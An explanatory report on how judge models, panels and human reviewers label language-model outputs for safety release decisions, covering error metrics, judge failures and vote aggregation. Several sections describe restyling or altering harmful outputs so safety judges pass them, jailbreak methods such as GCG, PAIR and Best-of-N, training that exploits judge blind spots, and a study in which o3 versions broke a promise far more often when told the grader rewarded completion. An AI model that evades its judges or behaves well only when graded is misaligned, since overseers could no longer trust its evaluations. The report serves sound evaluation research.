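# Using judge panels and human review for go/no-go decisions on safety-relevant language model outputs

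## What is being decided, and who can do the judging?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Before a company releases a new model or updates an existing one, it usually runs a safety evaluation. It sends the model thousands of prompts, many written to draw out dangerous responses, and checks the outputs for harm. Having people read every output is slow and expensive, so companies now give much of the reading to other language models.

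In this field, a judge is a language model or a smaller trained classifier that reads another model's output and labels it safe or harmful. A panel is several judges that label the same output. In human review, people read and label the outputs. Both kinds of labels inform go/no-go decisions, and a company that wants to rely on them needs to know how often harmful outputs are labelled safe and how often safe outputs are labelled harmful.

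### Two decisions with one name

People use "go/no-go" for two different decisions. One is the release decision, in which a company ships a model, replaces the current version with it, or holds it back. The other is output filtering, in which software checks each reply from a running model and lets it through or blocks it. The rest of this report is mainly about release decisions, but the same judges are often used for both, and people can easily misapply figures from one to the other.

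A filter has to judge a single text within moments, and each mistake affects one conversation. A release evaluation combines thousands of labels into a rate, and people have time to read a sample, measure the judge's errors and adjust the rate for them. If nobody does this, any consistent error by the judge biases the rate on which the release decision depends.

Detection rates from live use therefore don't carry over directly to release decisions. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has the model assess each conversation right after it responds. With one recent Claude model, the assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic uses several layers of checks, so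 another layer may still catch a conversation that the self-assessment misses. If a judge missed 22% of the harmful outputs in a release evaluation, there might be no other check to catch them. The 78% also measures only agreement with the stronger classifier, which makes errors of its own.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, makes a similar distinction between judges that score past cases and judges that work on live ones. A judge working on live cases is part of the clinical workflow and can affect a patient's care.

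### One evaluation from start to finish

*AILuminate* (2025) is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an independent organisation that builds tests for AI systems. Its documentation describes every step from prompt to grade.

The MLCommons benchmark starts with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half are written as if by a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. The other half are written as if by someone who knows a little about safety measures and adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert attacker, who would get far more harmful responses from the same system. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

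Software sends each prompt to the system under test and passes the response to a panel of judges. The panel applies a written standard. Under that standard, for example, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

The instructions given to a judge determine what counts as harmful. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour across languages, gives its judges the question, the answer and a few lines of guidance, and has them reply YES if the content is harmless or NO if it is harmful. The guidance counts refusals and gibberish as safe. That is sensible for counting harm, but a model that refused every request, even innocent ones, would get a perfect score. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) avoids this problem by asking its judge separately whether the response refuses and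 whether it contains usable harmful content.

MLCommons then uses the labels to calculate a failure rate, which is the number of violating responses divided by the total, and converts it into one of five grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires at most 0.1% violating responses, or 12 out of 12,000. The other four depend on how the system compares with a reference system built from the two best-scoring small open models. A system gets Very Good if its failure rate is at most half the reference system's, and Poor if it is at least three times as high. MLCommons wants the overall grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" A developer's own process follows the same steps with different prompts and thresholds, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists readiness to deploy among the decisions that such results inform.

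### Who does the labelling

Researchers once relied on simple text matching, which searches a response for set phrases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a text matcher run alongside the judge labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The use of language models as judges spread after 2023, the year in which two projects, MT-Bench and G-Eval, helped establish it (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). The main motive was cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes human evaluation of the most advanced models as prohibitively expensive.

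There are now four ways to arrange the work.

- **One judge** labels everything. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but any blind spot the judge has runs through the entire result.
- **A panel** labels everything, and a voting rule combines the votes. *When Safety Speaks a Language* takes the majority verdict of several models from different developers. MLCommons chose a panel partly because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer.
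- **People** label everything. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls human grading the gold standard for quality, and also expensive and slow.
- **A mix** gives the bulk of the outputs to judges and a small share to people.

Practitioners who say they use automated judging usually mean a mix of model and human judging. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, models grade the responses in pre-release safety evaluations, and human review serves as an additional check. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the same division of labour as common in deployment, in which people label a small subset and a judge labels a much larger one. Evaluators can also use the human labels to measure how good the judge is.

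### Measuring a judge's errors

Testing a judge requires a set of outputs with reference labels, which the tester treats as correct. Trained people usually provide these labels. MLCommons hired two companies to provide them, had three raters label each sampled response, and used the majority label.

Suppose a set of 1,000 outputs has 50 harmful ones according to the reference labels, and a judge reads them all.

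| | Judge labels harmful | Judge labels safe | Total | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 40 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 50 | 80% (sensitivity) |
| Safe outputs | 48 (false alarms) | 902 (passed) | 950 | 95% (specificity) |
| All outputs | 88 | 912 | 1,000 | 94% (accuracy) |

A miss is a harmful output that the judge labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe output that it labels harmful. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it labels safe. Neither measure changes with the proportion of harmful outputs, provided the outputs are of a similar kind.

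Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is close to useless here. The judge in the table is 94% accurate but misses one in five harmful outputs, and a program that labelled everything safe would be 95% accurate.

Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 40 out of 88, or 45%. It falls quickly as harmful outputs get rarer. The 5% in the table is realistic for a hard test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that one attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (both figures are from November 2026). At 1.4%, the judge in the table would catch 11 of 14 harmful outputs and raise 49 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be right.

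Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the table, the judge and the reference labels both class more than 90% of outputs as safe, so they would agree on 87% of outputs by chance, and kappa is 0.55. The same judge would score 0.75 on a set that was half harmful. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa because it varies with the share of harmful outputs, and because it measures consistency between two labellers when the question is whether the judge is right.

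The same agreement rate can mean different things depending on the make-up of the test set. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports about 94% agreement between its panel and people, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. With an even split, chance alone would produce only 50% agreement, so 94% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88, a much better result than the 94% in the table.

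Much of the statistical work on judges treats a correct or acceptable response as the "positive" case. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, sensitivity is the share of good responses that a judge accepts. In safety work the positive case is usually the harmful output, so sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags, and the share of good responses it accepts is called specificity.

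### What each error costs

A miss in a release evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, and it may hide a whole type of failure that nobody fixes before users encounter it. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes if someone reads the flags. If nobody does, it raises the measured failure rate and can delay or block an acceptable model, though the company can usually reverse that decision.

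Most people who build safety judges accept extra false alarms to avoid misses. MLCommons designed its panel to minimise misses and acknowledges that this leads to a high false-alarm rate. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI assistants that keep memories of past work, checked its judge against human labels and found 112 false alarms and 2 misses on the responses written with memory. The reported violation rate is then an upper bound on the true rate.

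The choice between two judges can depend on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid a miss. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges label 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. Judge B is more accurate, at 90% against 85%. But moving from B to A avoids 16 misses and adds 64 false alarms, so anyone who would accept more than four false alarms to avoid one miss should choose A.

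The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which A also scores highest. With 917 safe outputs and 83 violations, one miss lowers that score about as much as eleven false alarms. This ratio comes from the make-up of the test set, not from a judgment about safety. It is surely too low for instructions on making a nerve agent, and may be too high for mildly careless financial advice. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that the severity of an error should be set by its context, which in practice means different tolerances for different hazards.

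False alarms can also cause reviewers to miss real failures. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, where real failures are very rare. At first only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct, and the false ones drew analysts away from the failures that mattered. Changes to the judges, including a rule that repeated runs must all agree before a flag counts, raised that share to 49%. The changed judges still caught every failure in a test set, but those failures were synthetic and deliberately extreme, so the test doesn't show how many subtler failures the stricter rule misses.

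### Good enough for development, perhaps not for release

During development a team mostly wants to know whether this week's version is safer than last week's. A mediocre judge can answer that. Collot and colleagues give the formula for the failure rate that a judge reports:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The judge in the table flags 8.75% of outputs when the true rate is 5%. If the next version has a true rate of 3%, the judge flags 7.25%. Both figures are far too high, but they still show an improvement, though of 1.5 points instead of 2. The true difference is multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.75 here. As long as J is well above zero and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, a large enough sample of outputs will show which version is better.

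A release threshold is a different test because it depends on the absolute failure rate. With this judge, a model that never produced a harmful output would still show a failure rate of 5%, so the uncorrected rate could never show that a model met a 1% limit. *AILuminate* has the same problem with its Excellent grade, which has an absolute limit of 0.1%. False alarms from its panel largely cancel out of the relative grades, because they inflate the scores of both the tested system and the reference system. But a panel with a specificity of 99% would flag about 120 responses from a flawless system, ten times the number allowed for Excellent.

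Even comparing two versions fails if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the new version adds disclaimers to its harmful answers, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. The true rate of harmful answers could rise from 5% to 6% while the measured rate fell from 8.75% to 7.7%. Fiedler found a real case with exam questions, where the judge had to tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A comparison of the two models on biology that assumed equal error rates gave a confident result with the wrong sign.

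Development makes such a shift more likely, because a team that has spent months removing the failures its judge can detect will tend to be left with the ones it cannot. Anthropic's guide for engineers advises that occasional human review is enough once people have calibrated a judge closely against experts and the system is robust. The guide is mainly about automated tests during development, where a wrong result wastes a few days' work and the next run may correct it. Before a release, somebody has to check the judge again on outputs from the model about to ship.

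## How far can a single automated judge be trusted on safety?

On ordinary test sets, strong language models label harm nearly as well as people do. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges matched the agreed human labels on 178 and 177 of 185 responses to harmful requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* compared its judge with a person who had not seen the judge's labels and found a kappa of 0.86 on whether a response was unsafe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with one human annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other.

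But such tests often contain few harmful outputs. The kappas in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* are possible only if 15 of its 185 responses were harmful. Each judge missed one of the 15, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

A high agreement rate can also hide errors that are nearly all of the same kind. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, against human labels on 100 responses it had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. The judge agreed with people on 93% of them. But people labelled 112 of the 200 unsafe, so 13 of the judge's 14 errors must have been unsafe responses it had labelled safe, which is 13% of the responses it had passed.

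Agreement also depends heavily on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave the same responses to six judges and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two labellers. On violence, crime and self-harm, alpha was 0.60 in English. On financial advice and automated decisions such as credit scoring, it was −0.04, no better than chance, although the raw agreement was 74%. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of this advice unsafe, saying that a language model should not be giving it. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right, but the result would have depended on which judge was used.

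Automated judges are also weak on mental health. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares language models' judgments with a psychologist's. Gemini gave full marks for crisis handling to a reply that took the risk of self-harm too lightly, and Claude tended to flag crises where there were none.

### The same content in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested whether a judge's verdict changes with the way an output is written. The study took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, from the public JailbreakBench collection. Four open judges labelled them: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier. Another language model then rewrote every response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. New human labels matched the originals on at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response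 was harmful.

The story style caused the most trouble.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The largest rise, 24 percentage points, equals 12 of the 50 harmful responses. Three of the judges missed more harm in stories but also raised fewer false alarms, and these changes partly cancel out in the accuracy figure. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, while its misses rose from one to six. A new version of a model could therefore appear safer just because its tone is more literary.

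Eiras and colleagues also altered outputs to mislead the judges, without removing the harmful content. Some alterations led WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original set, to pass every harmful output. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on answer quality rather than harm. They found that resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

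### Outputs produced by attacks

Before a release, evaluators usually attack the model as well as ask it harmful questions directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well judges assess the outputs of such attacks. It is the largest human check of safety judges discussed here, and it found the worst judge performance.

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They used five methods. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged. GCG adds a string of text optimised by a computer search, and its variant GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts to guide that search. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

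People then scored outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid a labelling company to label another 4,272. The total is 6,642, so the figure of 6,442 also given in the paper is evidently a mistake. The four judges tested were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

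The paper describes three ways these outputs differ from the ones developers usually validate judges on. All three are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the outputs a judge was tested on and those it has to label.

- Attack shift: attacks can distort the text of the response, sometimes into something quite unlike normal writing.
- Model shift: each model has its own way of writing, and a judge validated on one may do worse on another.
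- Data shift: some subjects are harder than others. Subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The researchers measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The paper gives two figures for average accuracy, 57% and 53%. The effect of one shift also depends on the others. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

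Changing the judges' thresholds would not have made them reliable. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Combining the judges did not help much either. Averaging their scores produced no clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also measured how far the judges agreed on each output, with

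agreement = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and *p* is the share of judges that label the output harmful. Four judges score 1 if they are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several kinds of request the average was close to 1 and the judges were still consistently wrong. The judges also tended to fail on the same outputs. Three of them, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the others had got wrong.

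These errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless attempts would produce about 100 flags, so a method like Best-of-N, which makes many attempts, can be counted as successful without producing any harmful output. In one comparison, Best-of-N dropped from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for judge errors.

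The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for misses. The example judge in the previous section flagged 8.8% of outputs with a precision of 45%, so the corrected rate is 4%, below the true rate of 5%. A full correction would also divide by the judge's sensitivity.

### What the coin-flip result leaves open

The headline figure applies only to outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Labelling everything would have cost too much, so people labelled only those. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the counts show that the percentages are swapped. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were therefore false alarms.

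The screening removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, which almost any judge would pass. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 harmless outputs and the screening judge flags 500 of them. Another judge could be wrong on half of those 500 and right on the other 9,500, and still have a specificity of 97.5% across all 10,000.

The screening also removed every harmful output that StrongREJECT missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore provides evidence mostly about false alarms on hard cases, and little about how much harm judges miss overall. Missed harm matters more for a release decision, and the smaller *Know Thy Judge* is more informative about it.

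Two other things limit the result. First, the human labels counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, and some judges may apply a different definition. Second, the judges were open models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers left out commercial models as targets because those models change without notice and because submitting harmful requests for judgment often got accounts suspended.

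### Newer models as judges

Newer judges do better on standard sets, but several tests from 2026 still find serious weaknesses.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apply the safety policy they receive. Removing the policy from the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers then changed the policy, for instance by classifying any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

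The judges mostly understood the new rules. When the researchers kept the same definitions but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Training seems to have given them a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means. A company whose policy resembles those of the large developers may never notice the problem, but one with unusual rules, say for a medical or journalistic product, may be measuring compliance with somebody else's policy. Neutral labels are easy to try, though the judges fell short even with them.

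Judges also have difficulty with disguised language. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on Chinese responses to 8,877 adversarial requests. No judge was best at both catching harm and avoiding false alarms. Acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message, lowered the sensitivity of all seven. Language models produced the reference labels and experts audited only samples, so errors that those models share with the judges may have gone undetected.

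*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, examines what stronger models add when a cheaper judge is confidently wrong. It studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability that a response is harmful. In a common arrangement, the cheaper judge's confident verdicts stand and a stronger model reviews only the uncertain ones. On one public test set, the stronger model would never have reviewed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11%), because Jev confidently passed them. Jev raised no confident false alarms on that set.

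Showing such cases to a stronger model might not help. In a separate human audit of 200 responses, people labelled as harmful ten that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. These were all cases that another judge had already passed, so the result doesn't mean that the two models miss 90% of harm. The human labels were also uncertain. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21, and they never both labelled any of the ten harmful. The result suggests that a stronger judge won't settle borderline cases, on which people also disagree.

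When a judge evaluates an agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, it may have to open files to see what happened. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a judge built on Gemini 3 Flash opened no files in 64.5% of its completed runs, and often based its verdict on its instructions and a short description of the task. Its verdicts looked like any other judge's, so only a check of its activity logs could reveal the problem.

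### Judges related to the model they grade

Some errors come from the relationship between a judge and the model it grades. The best-known is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies confused deserved high ratings with bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed, and divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean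 no bias.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in that test, at 97%. Its few errors were concentrated on its own code. One plausible reason is that the misunderstanding that led a model to write a bug also keeps it from seeing the bug. Similarly, a model that doesn't recognise a piece of advice as dangerous may give that advice, then approve it when acting as a judge.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most affected. However, these conversations have no objective answer key, and some judges were harder on their own outputs than on others'. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its frontier judges. The size of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator has to measure it each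 time or avoid judges related to the model being tested.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges grading models trained on synthetic data and found less bias when the judge was less closely related to the model that generated the data. Its bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. A judge from another developer is therefore a sensible default, but it isn't enough if the model under test learned from that judge's outputs.

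A judge's risk rating can also depend on where the text appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Just telling the model that it had written the text did not have this effect. A release evaluation can avoid the problem by giving the judge each output in a new conversation.

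### Models trained to satisfy a judge

Developers also use judges during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the judge fails to detect some type of unsafe output, training can make the model produce more of it.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. The problem nearly disappeared when the judge had to work out its own answer before considering the model's, but that remedy has no obvious equivalent for judgments of harm, which have no single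 answer to compute.

The evidence is more mixed for safety. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained two small models with Jev as the judge and used other judges to estimate how much harm Jev was confidently passing. When the reward was Jev's probability, that amount fell in all 11 runs. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so even as the model became safer, Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained. An estimate of Jev's sensitivity made before training would then be too high for the finished model.

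The result was worse when the researchers reduced Jev's probability to a pass or fail. The harm that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. During the same training, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 29% to about 16%, so a team that checked only HarmBench would have seen an improvement.

In all these cases, training exploits the judge's errors even if the model has no notion of a judge. A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership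 preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what the grader was described as rewarding. Safety training might change this, and the experiment doesn't show how a released model behaves.

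If a released model did behave this way, a better judge would not solve the problem. The model might produce safe outputs throughout the evaluation because it expected a grader to reward them. The judge would be right to label those outputs safe, but evaluators could not assume that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is grading. As Højmark and colleagues point out, high scores on alignment evaluations would then not distinguish a reliably well-behaved model from one that is only pleasing the grader. To tell them apart, evaluators would need other evidence, such as tests that change what the model believes about its grader.

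### What a judge should pass before a release

No judge is reliable enough to use without testing it for the release at hand. The results above suggest the following requirements.

1. Fix the judge's model version, instructions and threshold, and test that exact combination. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for stress-testing judges, found no combination that was robust everywhere, and even small changes of format affected verdicts.

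2. Use new outputs from the model about to ship, including outputs from attacks, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include outputs that the judge passed, or it cannot reveal misses. None of it should have played a part in tuning the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to 80% agreement with people on a small subset reached only 51.9% on the full set.

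3. Report sensitivity and specificity separately for each serious hazard, with their uncertainty. If a judge misses none of *n* harmful outputs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Showing that it misses under 5% takes about 60 harmful outputs without a single miss, and showing under 1% takes about 300. For rare hazards the model may not produce that many, and evaluators will have to add harmful examples from elsewhere, which brings back the problem of distribution shift.

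4. Rewrite some of the harmful outputs in other styles and languages, have people confirm that they are still harmful, and see whether the judge still catches them. Then change a rule in the policy and check that the right verdicts change with it.

5. Choose a judge from a different developer that had no role in training the model. If that is impossible, compare its error rates on this model's outputs with those on unrelated models' outputs.

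6. Repeat the tests whenever the judge or the model changes. This can be very cheap if the labels already exist. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee, Moon and colleagues re-ran it on 4,324 stored outputs for $0.14 and found 29 confident misses on the set where the old version had 30. Stored outputs can only reveal changes in the judge, however, and a new version of the model needs new outputs and new human labels.

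The pass mark for a judge should depend on the hazard and on how close the measured failure rate is to the release threshold. A judge with a measured sensitivity of 80% may be good enough if the failure rate, corrected for the failures it misses, is far below the threshold. If the corrected rate is close to the threshold, or there are too few known harmful outputs to measure the judge's sensitivity, the judge can still help people find failures, but its verdicts shouldn't count as evidence that the model is safe.

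## What does a panel add, and how should its votes be combined?

If every judge has blind spots, one remedy is to ask several judges and combine their votes. How much this helps depends on which errors the judges share and on the rule that turns their votes into one label.

### Four reasons to use a panel

One benefit of a panel is that it averages out random error. A judge can give different verdicts on the same text even at settings that should remove randomness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran 11 judges repeatedly and found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, but the changes mostly cancelled out and moved its overall comparison of models by only 0.5 points. Averaging therefore matters more for the label on a single output than for a failure rate over thousands of outputs. Running one judge several times has the same effect, so averaging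 doesn't require a panel.

A panel can also reduce the effect of any one model's bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement between judges of sentiment and toxicity. Combining judges reduced the average bias. Adding a second judge helped most, and going beyond three helped little.

A panel may also protect against an attack or a training process that exploits one judge's weaknesses, because the other judges may not share them. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a girl humiliates a sexist boy. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B all labelled it safe, but two models in a panel of three different models flagged it. This protection is only partial. In Zhou's experiment, training a model to satisfy one judge also misled judges from other families.

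Finally, a panel may reveal a borderline case by splitting its votes, whereas a single judge gives that case the same "safe" label as a clear one. Chen and colleagues found that the share of harmful outputs rose with each additional flag from a panel of three, and rose most between one flag and two. Outputs with split votes are therefore natural candidates for human review. Unanimous votes can still be wrong, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for several kinds of request.

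### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose each voter is right with probability *p*, and the voters make their errors independently. If *p* is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Adding voters lowers that probability if *p* is below one half, so a single voter is best in that case.

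The proof works by adding two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. In that case, one existing voter can be treated as breaking a tie among the others. Given such a tie, the new voters correct a wrong result if the tie-breaker is wrong and both new voters are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They spoil a right result if the tie-breaker is right and both new voters are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger exactly when *p* is above one half.

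| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

A safety panel has to meet the "better than chance" condition separately for harmful outputs, where *p* is the judges' sensitivity, and for safe outputs, where *p* is their specificity. A judge can be accurate overall and still catch less than half of some type of harm. For example, in *Know Thy Judge*, ShieldGemma missed 70% of harmful responses rewritten as stories. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same miss rate would miss 78% of them.

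The independence condition is harder to meet because language models learn from similar data and tend to fail on the same outputs. Several votes can therefore carry little more information than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes for this reason that majority voting is "not a generic reliability amplifier".

### The first panels of small models

In early 2024 the usual judge was GPT-4, then one of the largest and most expensive models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing it with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The paper's six datasets covered question answering and chat, not safety. For factual questions, each judge labelled an answer right or wrong and the panel took the most common label, while for chat the panel averaged the judges'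 scores.

The researchers compared the labels on three question sets with human labels, using Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member alone | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it was barely better than its best member on two of them and slightly worse on the third. The best member varied by set, so the panel's main benefit was that it removed the need to choose the best judge in advance. On Natural Questions, telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the gap between it and the panel.

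The evidence on bias was stronger. On questions that required several steps of research, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge gave various models with the accuracy people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. Individual judges also tended to score their own answers most generously. In the chat rankings, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth.

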